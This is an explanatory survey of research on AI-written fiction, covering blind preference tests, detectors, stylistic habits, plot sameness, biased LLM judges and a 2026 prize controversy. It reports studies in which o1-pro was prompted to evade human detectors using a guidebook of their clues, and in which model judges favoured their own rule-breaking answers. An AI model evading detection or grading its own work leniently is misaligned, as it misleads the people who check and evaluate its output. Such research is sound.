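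Several writers responded that the value of writing lies in the process or in the author's experience, neither of which a blind comparison measures. One also said that MFA programmes make writers sound alike, much as AI does. If so, writers with more unusual styles might be harder for a model to beat.

### Imitating someone else's voice

In the study's published comparisons, creative writing students chose between the fine-tuned models' imitations of famous authors and imitations by other students. The authors' original writing appeared only in the style test, as a reference. The researchers left it out of the comparisons because readers might have recognized it or found it online. Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, which introduces a podcast with the novelists Vauhini Vara and Karan Mahajan, says instead that creative writing students preferred AI imitations of Díaz, Sigrid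 Nunez and Tulathimutte "to the writers themselves", or could not tell them apart.

Beating an imitator is much easier than beating the original author. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that an MFA student who has spent years developing a personal voice may be only a fair mimic of Margaret Atwood. They defend the task by arguing that writers have long learned by imitation, and they point out that participants could choose whom to imitate. The task is therefore a reasonable test of skill, but it doesn't test the skill that gets a novel published. Comparing each student's own best page with a model's would test that better.

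The fine-tuned models had also been trained thousands of times on this exact exercise, turning a description into a passage by one author. The writers had 20 excerpts, plus whatever they had already read. This advantage matters a lot if the question is whether GPT-4o writes better than an MFA student in general, but not if the question is what a specially trained model can produce.

Neither the writers nor the models had to invent the events, because they worked from summaries of passages by successful authors. The summaries set out who was present, what happened and often what it meant. The test therefore leaves out much of what made GPT-4 lose to the novelist Patricio Pron, who had only a title to start from.

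A smaller problem is that the writers also served as judges. A judge who had imitated the same passage might favour a text that made choices similar to their own, whether a person or a model wrote it. Expert judges who had not written for the study would avoid this, but writers were hard to recruit because some did not want to work with AI researchers.

In rare cases, the researchers also replaced a fine-tuned model's excerpt with a new one because the first copied the original or left out part of the summary. They then used GPT-4o to correct grammar, awkward phrasing and logical inconsistencies in the models' outputs. They describe no similar editing of the human excerpts. This is far less selection than picking the best of many attempts, and it can hardly explain a 74% share for style. It could have made some difference to the experts' 58% for quality, since a single clumsy sentence might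 decide a close comparison.

Chakrabarty and colleagues checked the fine-tuned excerpts for copied text and found little overlap with the originals. But Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuning on one author's books can make models reproduce long passages by other authors. A check against the first author's work would miss these passages.

### Longer texts, newer models and known authorship

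Neither study shows whether a fine-tuned model can keep up this standard for a whole story. A model could write thirty good excerpts in Kazuo Ishiguro's style and still be unable to withhold a secret for two hundred pages, as he often does. Chakrabarty and Dhillon chose short excerpts partly because they thought models could not yet write long, coherent narratives without human help.

Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words costs a median of $81, against $25,000 for the same amount of writing at the rate they paid their participants. The $81 doesn't cover the work someone would still have to do to plan the book, prompt the model scene by scene and edit the result. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) examines whether such books take sales from human authors.

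The three prompted models date from 2024, and neither study repeated the test with a 2026 model, which might do much better with the same prompt. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz from March 2026 in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI's. The result is little evidence about other passages. Readers also knew that AI had written some of the passages, because the quiz was called "Who's a better writer: A.I. or humans?"

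*Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026) compared AI scripts for short dramas with each other and with the human originals. One model used a library of writing skills it had learned from novels. Five readers, two of whom co-wrote the paper, preferred its scripts to those of a model with an empty library in 49 of 75 judgements. The one professional screenwriter on the panel preferred the AI script to the human original in 9 of 15 pairs. Random choices would favour the AI script in at least nine pairs about 30% of the time, so this result is compatible with no preference or a modest preference either way.

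None of the readers in the fine-tuning studies knew which text was the AI's. In Haverals and Martin's experiment with Queneau, correct labels lowered the AI's share of people's choices by 7.5 percentage points. The same drop here would leave general readers preferring the fine-tuned model's writing by about 62% to 38%, and experts almost evenly split.

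## Practised readers, detection software and large samples of text

Most readers in these tests could not tell a model's stories or poems from a person's, even where the detector Pangram or a simple rule about rhyme could separate the two.

In 2021 Clark and colleagues tried to teach people to recognise machine-written text. Untrained crowd workers had done no better than chance on GPT-3's text, so the researchers gave new groups one of three short lessons before the same task. Accuracy was 52% after written advice about what to look for, 53% after comparing human and machine passages with the same opening, and 55% after practice passages with explained answers. The practice passages also doubled the share of people's comments that concerned content, from 25% to 50%. But agreement between judges stayed very low, so they still didn't know which features of the content to look for.

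### Readers who use the models to write

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found readers who could tell machine-written articles from human ones. They used 300 nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words, in five batches of 60. Half came from American publications such as The New York Times and Smithsonian Magazine. For each of these, a model wrote a counterpart from the same title and subtitle. The researchers hired nine freelancers to judge the articles and explain every verdict, but gave them no training and never told them whether they were right.

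Four of the nine readers did not use language models for writing. On the first batch, written by GPT-4o, they flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, though they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The other five, who often used models to write or edit, caught 93% of the same AI articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five practised readers was wrong on only one of all 300 articles.

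The researchers noticed the first of the five readers because she or he scored almost perfectly on the first batch, and then recruited four people with similar backgrounds. Results from that batch may therefore slightly overstate the group's accuracy, but the vote also made only one error on the next 240 articles. It never labelled a human-written article as machine-written, though with 150 such articles, that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 2% for this kind of error.

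Individual readers were much less reliable than the vote. One caught only five of 30 articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, because the reader took the model's contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. Another wrongly flagged nine of the 30 human articles in the Claude batch. Voting helped because the readers watched for different things. One noticed names, for example, and another how people in the articles talked. The vote missed one AI article in 150, which is about what would be expected if the five readers had made their mistakes independently.

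The readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, especially words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "vibrant". Sentence structure, including the habit of listing exactly three things, came up in 36%. They also mentioned grammar that was too perfect (25%), a lack of originality (24%) and quotations that all sounded like the same speaker (22%). Someone called Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. The four less practised readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI and expected people to write more correctly than machines, much as Clark and colleagues' judges had.

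The researchers then tried to fool the practised readers. They paraphrased one batch of articles. For another, they paid the readers to list their clues, turned the lists into a guidebook and told o1-pro to write articles that anyone using the guidebook would fail to detect. The table shows the share of AI articles caught by the readers' vote and by three detectors.

| AI articles by | Readers' vote | Pangram | GPTZero | Binoculars |
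|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 97% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 100% | 77% | 73% |
| o1-pro with the guidebook | 100% | 90% | 47% | 7% |

Paraphrasing may even have made the articles easier to identify as AI-written. The readers mentioned typical AI words in 88% of their correct explanations for the paraphrased articles, compared with 70% for GPT-4o's originals.

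These readers knew that they were looking for AI, and some of them may have been unusually talented. But *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), which used a larger sample of the public, collected 2,318 judgements of news text written by six families of models and concluded that people could not tell it from human writing. The results are compatible because few members of the public regularly edit a chatbot's prose.

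### What detectors get wrong

A detector produces a false positive when it labels a human text as AI, and a false negative when it labels an AI text as human. Most detectors give each text a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a text counts as AI. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so a good detector with a high threshold can miss as many AI texts as a bad detector.

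Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 passages from news, blogs, consumer reviews, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés. The AI passages came from four 2025 models. Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text, or the reverse, in medium and long passages. According to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*, its error rates on short passages were generally below 1% and reached 2% at worst. GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged at most 1% of longer human texts, but struggled with very short ones and with AI text disguised by a "humanizer" program. The fourth detector, the open-source RoBERTa, was far worse. The Becker Friedman Institute's research brief on the study (2025) gives a false positive rate of up to 78% for open-source detection.

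To compare detectors fairly, Jabarian and Imas propose a policy cap, the highest false positive rate an institution will accept. The institution sets each detector's threshold to stay within the cap, then compares how much AI text each one misses. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram still detected AI text accurately.

A cap this strict is reasonable because most of the writers being checked are usually innocent. Suppose students hand in 10,000 essays, 500 of them written by AI. A detector that flags all 500 but has a false positive rate of 1% also flags 95 honest students, 16% of everyone it flags. At 0.5%, it flags about 48 honest students. Checking that a detector meets the cap takes a lot of text, since even no false positives on 600 human passages only just rules out a rate above 0.5%. The 1,992 passages average about 330 per genre, including the AI ones, which is too few to show that a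 detector meets the cap in each genre separately.

A detector's false positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per sentence or per essay. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Do AI Detectors Work?*, the detection company Turnitin has given a false positive rate of 4% for single sentences. If errors on different sentences are independent, a 25-sentence essay written entirely by a person has a 64% chance of having at least one sentence flagged.

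Bloomberg Businessweek also describes a test in which detection software flagged more than half of the essays by non-native English students. The best-known evidence of this bias is "GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers", which Weixin Liang and colleagues published in the journal *Patterns* in 2023, according to the bibliography of *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026). Detectors that measure how predictable a text is could plausibly have this bias, because people writing in a second language often use common words and simple constructions.

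It is unclear whether current detectors still have this bias. Jabarian and Imas's six genres did not include student essays. A newer test did, and Pangram 4.1 flagged none of its 9,687 English documents reliably known to be human-written. If even a hundred of those had been by non-native writers, a bias as large as the one measured in 2023 would have produced dozens of false positives. That is encouraging, but answering the question properly requires running current detectors on essays by native and non-native writers and comparing the error rates.

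That newer test also shows that chatbots have themselves become good at detection. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single document and a plain prompt, with no web access or examples. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human documents. On a smaller sample that also included texts of mixed authorship, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker and another for Google DeepMind, but the team has published its prompt, so others can check the results.

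Some of these public documents might have been in the models' training data. Desai and colleagues therefore also tested the models on 200 stories that appeared after the training data ended, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. Claude Opus 5.5 could also name the company behind 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Texts with mixed authorship are harder to judge. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or edited the prose, Fable 5.2 judged the prose correctly 81% of the time. Some of those texts contain little AI writing, since the lightest edits in one collection changed only about 2% of the words. Detectors also do worse on imitation. When Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, each missed at most 0.7% of ordinary AI text but did much worse when models had an author's writing to imitate, according to The Decoder's *AI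 text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. Pangram had also missed nearly all the excerpts GPT-4o wrote after being fine-tuned on an author's books.

### What many texts reveal

The detection methods of 2023 were much weaker on single texts, so Helm and colleagues asked how different GPT-4's writing was from people's overall. Their measure, tau, compares the error of a detection rule with the error of guessing:

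tau = 1 − (error of the rule) / (error of guessing)

Tau is 0 if a rule does no better than guessing and 1 if it never errs. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, guessing is wrong half the time, so a rule that is wrong 25% of the time has a tau of 0.5. The researchers call a model "tau-undetectable", which is confusing because a higher tau means the model is easier to detect. For the best possible judge, tau equals the total variation distance that limits accuracy.

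Helm and colleagues collected 100 human texts and 100 by each model in four genres: encyclopedia introductions, news, medical answers and stories. For each of four detection rules, they took the genre in which the model was easiest to detect. The average tau was 0.54 for GPT-4, which means that a rule is right 77% of the time, and 0.82 for ChatGPT's earlier model. They advised against using such rules to judge individual texts. If a rule with the GPT-4 average were applied to eleven texts from one source, its majority verdict would be right about 98% of the time, assuming that it is equally accurate on human and model texts and that its errors are independent.

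Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) studied style in more detail in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2025. They gave models about 500 words from each of thousands of human texts, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic papers, and asked for the next 500 words in the same style and tone. They then counted 66 features of grammar and vocabulary in the models' continuations and in the human originals.

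GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people did. One of its sentences reads, "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It also used 2.1 times as many nouns made from verbs or adjectives, and used "camaraderie" and "tapestry" more than 150 times as often as people did. Given only the 66 features, a classifier predicted whether a text came from a person or from one of six models. It misclassified 4.2% of model texts as human and 9.8% of human texts as model-written.

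Any single feature is weak evidence that a model wrote a text. A person may well write "tapestry", and in a novel nobody would notice. But the word appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's texts, so an editor who read a hundred of them would probably notice the repetition. Part of the problem is that GPT-4o used words suited to lyrical fiction even in newspaper articles and academic papers.

Reinhart and colleagues also found a likely cause. Meta's Llama 3 was available both as a base model, which only continues text, and as an instruction-tuned model, which is trained further to follow requests. The base versions used most features about as often as people did. The tuned versions differed more from people, and the larger ones differed about as much as the smaller ones. So the habits seem to come mainly from how companies train their assistants, and different training could presumably change them.

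*Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) and the study by Reinhart and colleagues examined models that are now old, and some of the models' habits have since changed. An analysis by The Economist, quoted by Gruber (2026), found that only Claude still uses more em dashes than people do, while ChatGPT now uses fewer than any other writer in the analysis. A reader who learned to spot ChatGPT by its dashes would now suspect the wrong texts. The models have other habits instead, such as longer sentences with fewer commas and hardly any brackets.

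### A hundred endings to one story

Repeated plots are harder for an editor to fix than vocabulary. In a paper published in PNAS, Xu and colleagues at Microsoft Research gave GPT-4 the beginning of Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up" and had it continue the story 100 times. In the story, a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's endings resembled Kafka's. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery as a landmark.

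Any one of these endings might seem fine. The bakery is even a nice concrete detail, until the reader has met it several times.

To measure this repetition, Xu and colleagues cut stories into short segments. They had a model write 20 alternative continuations from each point before a segment, and GPT-4 checked how many contained something similar to it. If a share p of the continuations does, the segment scores −log p (natural logarithm). A segment matched in half the continuations scores 0.7, and one matched in one of 20 scores 3.0. The final score averages over all the earlier points, giving more weight to those near the beginning of the story.

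In one human-written story from Reddit, people in a block of flats find notes under their doors that say "DUCK!" In the last sentence, a woman comes out of a dark room and holds up hers, which says "Goose". That twist scored 13.82, while a passage in which the neighbours wonder why everyone cares scored 3.00. Four people rated how surprising segments of AI stories were, and their ratings agreed moderately with the scores (a correlation of 0.55).

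Human stories for 50 Reddit prompts and 50 television plots scored significantly higher than those by GPT-4 or Llama 3. Llama 3's stories scored only 0.6 points higher on television plots and 1.6 points higher on Reddit prompts when GPT-4 wrote the alternatives, while the gap between Llama 3 and people was more than 6 points. An editor who received stories from several models would therefore still see many of the same ideas.

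The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because it tests human stories against what a model would write, not what other people would write. If 100 people continued Kafka's story, many might also have the policeman say "second left", and few of their endings would be as strange as Kafka's. One person asked for 100 endings would probably repeat ideas too. The scores show that models often produce the same plots as one another but seldom the plots that people wrote. Researchers would need many human continuations of the same openings to show that people vary more.

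Asking for more variety helps, but it takes much more computation. For one prompt, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 versions of each segment of a story and kept the most unusual one each time. This took about 2,000 times as many calls to the model as an ordinary story. The result scored as high as human stories when compared with 20 alternatives, but 6.4 points below the human story for the same prompt when compared with 100.

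A better prompt may be a cheaper solution. Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, had GPT-5 write first chapters of novels in three genres. The short prompt was little more than "Write the first chapter of a literary novel." The detailed prompt asked for original work, told GPT-5 to plan first and included the biography of an imaginary author based on a real one. Software then compared the content, form and style of every pair of texts within a genre. A higher number in the table means the texts were more alike.

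| | Prize-nominated fiction | Science fiction | Mystery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human novels | 0.635 | 0.653 | 0.647 |
| GPT-5, short prompt | 0.682 | 0.665 | 0.657 |
| GPT-5, detailed prompt | 0.580 | 0.601 | 0.610 |

With the detailed prompt, GPT-5's chapters were more varied than the human novels. This is good evidence that the sameness of a model's writing depends partly on what people ask for. But much of the variety probably came from the biographies, because chapters that shared a biography had an average similarity of 0.71. The measure is also broad, so two chapters with the same plot could score as different if their settings and periods differed. Wilkens also compared chapters with whole novels, and averaging over a whole book may make human novels look more alike than their chapters are.

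### Passing for human by writing worse

In a Turing test, a judge chats by text with an unseen partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave 500 transcripts of such chats to 109 students who had not taken part in them. The students judged the best GPT-4 chatbot to be human 78% of the time and the real people 58% of the time. The original judges were right in 65% of the chats, and the students in 49%.

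This result shows that the students had the wrong idea of how a machine writes. They relied on badly chosen clues in the transcripts, and many said that they had begun by checking grammar and formality and later looked for forced slang instead. Nobody asked them whether a conversation was interesting or well written, so GPT-4's success at being taken for a person doesn't show that it wrote better than people did.

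A model can therefore improve its chances of passing as human by writing less carefully. In Russell and colleagues' test, o1-pro's slang and contractions led one practised reader to judge every article the model wrote with the guidebook to be human. Good writing can reduce those chances, since the same group of readers treated flawless grammar as a sign of AI.

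## When language models judge the writing

Expert readers are scarce, and nobody can read as fast as a model can write. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes a benchmark in which 50 models wrote 500 stories each. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 750 hours to read them all once. Seven language models graded them all instead. Anyone with the same model and prompt can also rerun the grading and get much the same scores.

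A machine judge receives a prompt that contains the text and instructions for marking it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes the usual formats: the judge gives a score on a scale, picks the better of two texts, or answers yes or no to each item in a rubric. When models pick between two texts, they often choose by position. In comparisons that Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, the order of the two texts typically decided 40% of a model's choices. Careful testers therefore show every pair in both orders.

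Some developers train a judge on human choices instead of relying on a prompt. The trained judge gives each text a number, and training adjusts the numbers so that the texts people chose score higher. In the most common version, if two texts score a and b, then

chance that people prefer the first text = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%.

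### Full marks for every AI story

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people and a machine judge rate the same 200 stories. They took 100 at random from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, so the human writers were again people who post there. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the other 100, 20 each, from different prompts on the forum. The judge was Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta that had written none of the stories.

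Both the 115 human raters and Llama scored stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without being told who wrote them. Llama scored each quality in a separate conversation because, in early trials, its scores tended to rise and fall together when it gave all eleven at once.

| | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Llama: human stories | Llama: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
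| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Average of all eleven | 3.15 | 3.30 | 4.49 | 4.89 |

People rated the AI stories significantly higher on two qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and their ratings did not differ significantly on the other nine. Neither difference is clearly significant after a standard correction for testing eleven qualities. Llama rated the AI stories significantly higher on all eleven, and its average gap was nearly three times as large as people's.

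The human ratings don't show that the stories were equally good. The 95% interval for the difference in creativity ratings runs from about 0.14 points in favour of the human stories to 0.36 in favour of the AI stories. Translation may also have obscured differences in style. Most raters were native Italian speakers, and those who chose to read in Italian saw the human stories in a translation by Gemini 3 Pro, so both the human and AI stories they compared were in a model's wording.

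Llama gave every AI story a 5, the highest score, on six qualities, including originality and creativity. Because of this ceiling effect, the scores can't be used to tell which AI story is best or how much higher the AI stories would have scored on a longer scale. On creativity, Llama rated the AI stories 0.10 points above the human ones, which is no larger than the gap of 0.11 in people's ratings. Llama's gap is statistically significant only because some human stories lost marks and no AI story did.

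Other judges mark much too harshly. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), a model rated 300 story plots, half of them classed as creative. It gave only three plots high enough scores on logic and originality to count as creative, and its scores correlated only weakly with those of human reviewers (0.159).

Tutone and colleagues also checked whether Llama ranked the human stories in the same order as people did. They used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two judges rank every pair of stories the same way and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. The correlation was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, so Llama's surprise scores did not predict whether a story would surprise a reader.

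The low figures are partly due to noise in the human ratings, since each story had only about two. If two readers' ratings of the same story have an ordinary correlation of 0.2, even a judge whose scores exactly matched readers' average opinion would have a correlation of only 0.58 with the mean of two ratings. The result for elaboration may therefore be respectable. Noise is a poorer explanation for the result for surprise, because the same readers supplied both sets of ratings.

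Tutone and colleagues also tested seven automatic measures, which score a text without using a language model as a judge. One of them, the Creativity Index, measures how much of a text's wording does not already appear on the web. Its correlation with people's creativity ratings was 0.07. The strongest correlation for any measure was 0.29, between repetitive sentence patterns and elaboration. These measures may be useful for describing style, but they can't replace human readers.

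### Why a machine judge favours AI text

Llama can't have been favouring its own work here. Żatuchin tested whether models do so, using data from Laurito and colleagues, who had five models choose between human and AI descriptions of products, research papers and films. The five models had written the AI descriptions themselves, so he could compare how often a model chose its own text with how often it chose another model's. For products, models chose their own text 78.8% of the time and another model's 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of text, the advantage for a model's own writing was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

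The models' shared preference for AI text was far larger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a stake in the result, but the counts he used are public.

Models do favour their own work in some other settings. Pombal and colleagues tested this with rules that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass an answer that broke a rule if they had written it themselves. OpenAI's grader for professional work may have had the same bias.

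Familiar wording could explain why models like one another's text. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. If the model gives each word a probability p, then

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p).

A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words each time. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that model judges favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, whoever had written them. In Tutone and colleagues' study, Llama tended to give higher scores to stories that were more predictable to it, even for novelty and originality. People also rated predictable stories slightly higher for effectiveness, so Llama's scores may exaggerate a preference that readers share.

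Length is another possible cause, but its effect is easy to misjudge because people often prefer longer texts too. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for machine judges, therefore measures only how much more often a judge picks the longer text than people do on the same pairs. A judge can learn to prefer longer texts from its training data. In *LitBench* (2026), Fein, Russo and colleagues found that the more popular of two Reddit stories was the longer one 65% of the time. A judge trained on such pairs strongly preferred longer stories, so they balanced the lengths. Tutone and colleagues sampled their human stories at random, so length could account for part of Llama's preference.

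The clearest evidence that polish matters comes from comparing versions of the same passage. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) included pairs that matched an AI passage with an edited version of it, so the two shared most of their content. GPT-4o picked the version that experts preferred only 38% of the time, and OpenAI's later model o3 only 41%. Żatuchin's review cites a study in which rewriting competing answers in a single style cut judges' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. Style therefore seems to explain a good part of the bias, though no one has cleanly separated polish from predictability, since polished prose is often predictable. *The Silent Judge* (Mariorivad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) confirmed that labels also sway machine judges, but Llama was not shown any.

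Adding more machine judges helps less than adding more people if the machines have similar preferences. *LitReview Arena* (2026) tested judges on reviews of scientific literature. Two models from different companies agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every quality, including those on which they agreed poorly with experts. Their agreement with each other alone would have made them look reliable.

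### What the leaderboards take as the truth

Creative-writing leaderboards rank models by the quality of their stories, and many depend on a machine judge. EQ-Bench, which scored leading models above stories from *The New Yorker*, uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its scores reflect Claude's preferences. Surge AI reports that EQ-Bench's judge agreed with expert writers "as little as 43%" of the time. That is presumably the lowest of several figures, and Surge AI sells human ratings, so it benefits from making machine judges look bad.

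In its example, someone asked for a short story about leaving high school for college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. The model ranked second on EQ-Bench put four metaphors into its first five sentences, including "More like a hound circling a tree, nose to bark, tail to the past." Several experts unanimously preferred a plainer story by Gemini 3 Flash. EQ-Bench's judge preferred the second-ranked model's story and scored it higher for coherence.

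Professional screenwriters, poets and other writers made over 5,000 blind comparisons for Surge AI's own leaderboard, Hemingway-bench. Their judgments are a much better ground truth for ranking models. But the writers compared models only with one another, so the leaderboard can't show whether any model writes as well as a person.

The Lech Mazur benchmark used to average grades from 0 to 10. Its judges now compare pairs of stories, which avoids a ceiling on scores because one story can always beat another. But a model's rating can now change when other models are added or removed, even if its stories stay the same. Epoch AI stopped updating its copy of the scores for this reason, and labels the benchmark "Flawed".

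LitBench uses Reddit upvotes as its measure of which story is better. Fein and colleagues collected 2,480 pairs of stories, each pair written for the same prompt, in which one story had clearly more upvotes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, picked the more popular story 73% of the time, and the best specially trained judges did so 78% of the time. The people who upvote these stories favor twists and jokes, and they are not expert readers.

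The trained judge did much worse on new stories by AI. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and crowd workers compared the story the judge rated highest with the one it rated lowest. The workers agreed with the judge only 56.4% of the time. The best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart, so either the stories were much alike or the judge had learned little about what makes an AI story good.

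### How well do the best judges agree with experts?

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) used 1,800 pairs of AI texts and removed easy clues, such as grammatical errors and large differences in length. Annotators with eight hours of training chose the more creative text in each pair. Fourteen language models matched the annotators' choices 53.9% of the time on average, and the best reached 68.7% in English. One trained judge scored 81.8%, but two others of the same type scored 57% and 63%, so the method alone doesn't explain the high score.

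Newer models had not solved the problem by mid-2026. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a sample of 526 of these pairs. GPT-5.2 agreed with the annotators 53% of the time, or 57% with a rubric, while Qwen3-32B, a small open model, reached 64%.

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a model to judge writing, using 1,282 AI-written passages that professional writers had improved. They taught it to score each improved version above the original. The table shows how often this model and two ordinary ones agreed with people's choices on five sets of pairs.

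| Pairs compared | Trained judge | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages and AI passages | 99.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% |
| New Yorker stories and AI stories | 80.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% |
| AI passages and edited versions | 72.6% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| Award-winning authors and MFA imitators | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
| Chatbot answers, judged by the public | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 64.3% | 40.9% |

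GPT-4o's 7.5% means it preferred the AI's passage to the human one more than nine times in ten. In another example, a model preferred an AI's version of a restaurant scene to the original by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux.

The trained judge scored 99.8% on the same pairs, but the detector Pangram, which doesn't assess quality, scored 100%. A judge could therefore get full marks just by recognizing AI prose and marking it down. Without these pairs, the trained judge averages 67.9% and o3 63.5%, so most of its lead over o3 disappears. On pairs in which people wrote both texts, the two judges are level.

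Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared the trained judge with nine professional writers on new passages. The judge agreed with them 66% of the time, and 72.2% when its two scores differed by more than a point. A user could rely on such a judge when its scores are far apart and ask a person when they are close.

### Where machine judges do well

Language models are much more reliable judges when a question has something close to a right answer. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a model judged whether stories followed the prompt and were complete, and identified their genre, style and tone. It agreed with people 89.9% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. There is little reason to pay people to sort thousands of stories by genre or discard those that stop halfway.

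An imperfect language model can still judge writing better than crowd workers, the cheapest human judges. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared ratings of summaries by two models and a group of crowd workers with experts' ratings of the same summaries. The models agreed with the experts far more than the crowd workers did on coherence, consistency and relevance. On fluency, both the models and the crowd workers tended to disagree with the experts.

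Some models have also become better judges of fiction. When GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 applied the 14 yes-or-no tests to the *New Yorker* and AI stories, their verdicts had almost no correlation with the experts', according to *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026). On pairs of those stories, o3 later agreed with the experts 85.4% of the time. Choosing the better of two stories is easier than applying each test, particularly when one is from *The New Yorker*, but GPT-4o agreed with the experts on only 56.2% of the same pairs.

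Even a judge that is right two thirds of the time can help a writer choose between drafts. Chakrabarty and colleagues had a model write 20 edited versions of a passage and used their trained judge to pick one. The professional writers ranked that version against the first draft and an edit picked at random. The judge's choice had an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the first draft.

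## Literary prizes and book sales

Judges of literary prizes choose a few stories from thousands, often without knowing the entrants' names. If some entrants use AI, a prize becomes a kind of blind preference test with expert readers. But it wasn't designed as one, and nobody may know for certain which entries a model helped to write. Several prizes had this problem in 2026, when critics accused authors of using AI and the authors denied it.

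### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize is free to enter, accepts only unpublished fiction and picks a winner from each of five regions before choosing an overall winner. The judges don't see the writers' names. Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) reports 7,806 entries for 2026. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove", a story by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir about a man who tries and fails to kill his wife. The judges called its language "precise yet richly evocative", according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*.

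The magazine Granta published the regional winners on 12 May, and readers soon alleged that AI had written Nazir's story, citing habits in the prose and results from detectors. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that when the detector Pangram was given every winning story since 2012, it flagged Nazir's and those of two other writers as involving at least some AI. According to *The serpent in the code* (Global Voices, 2026), Granta asked Claude about the story and got the answer that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". One answer from a chatbot is weak evidence unless someone has measured how often the same question leads it to wrongly attribute human writing to AI. Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, said that perhaps nobody would ever know.

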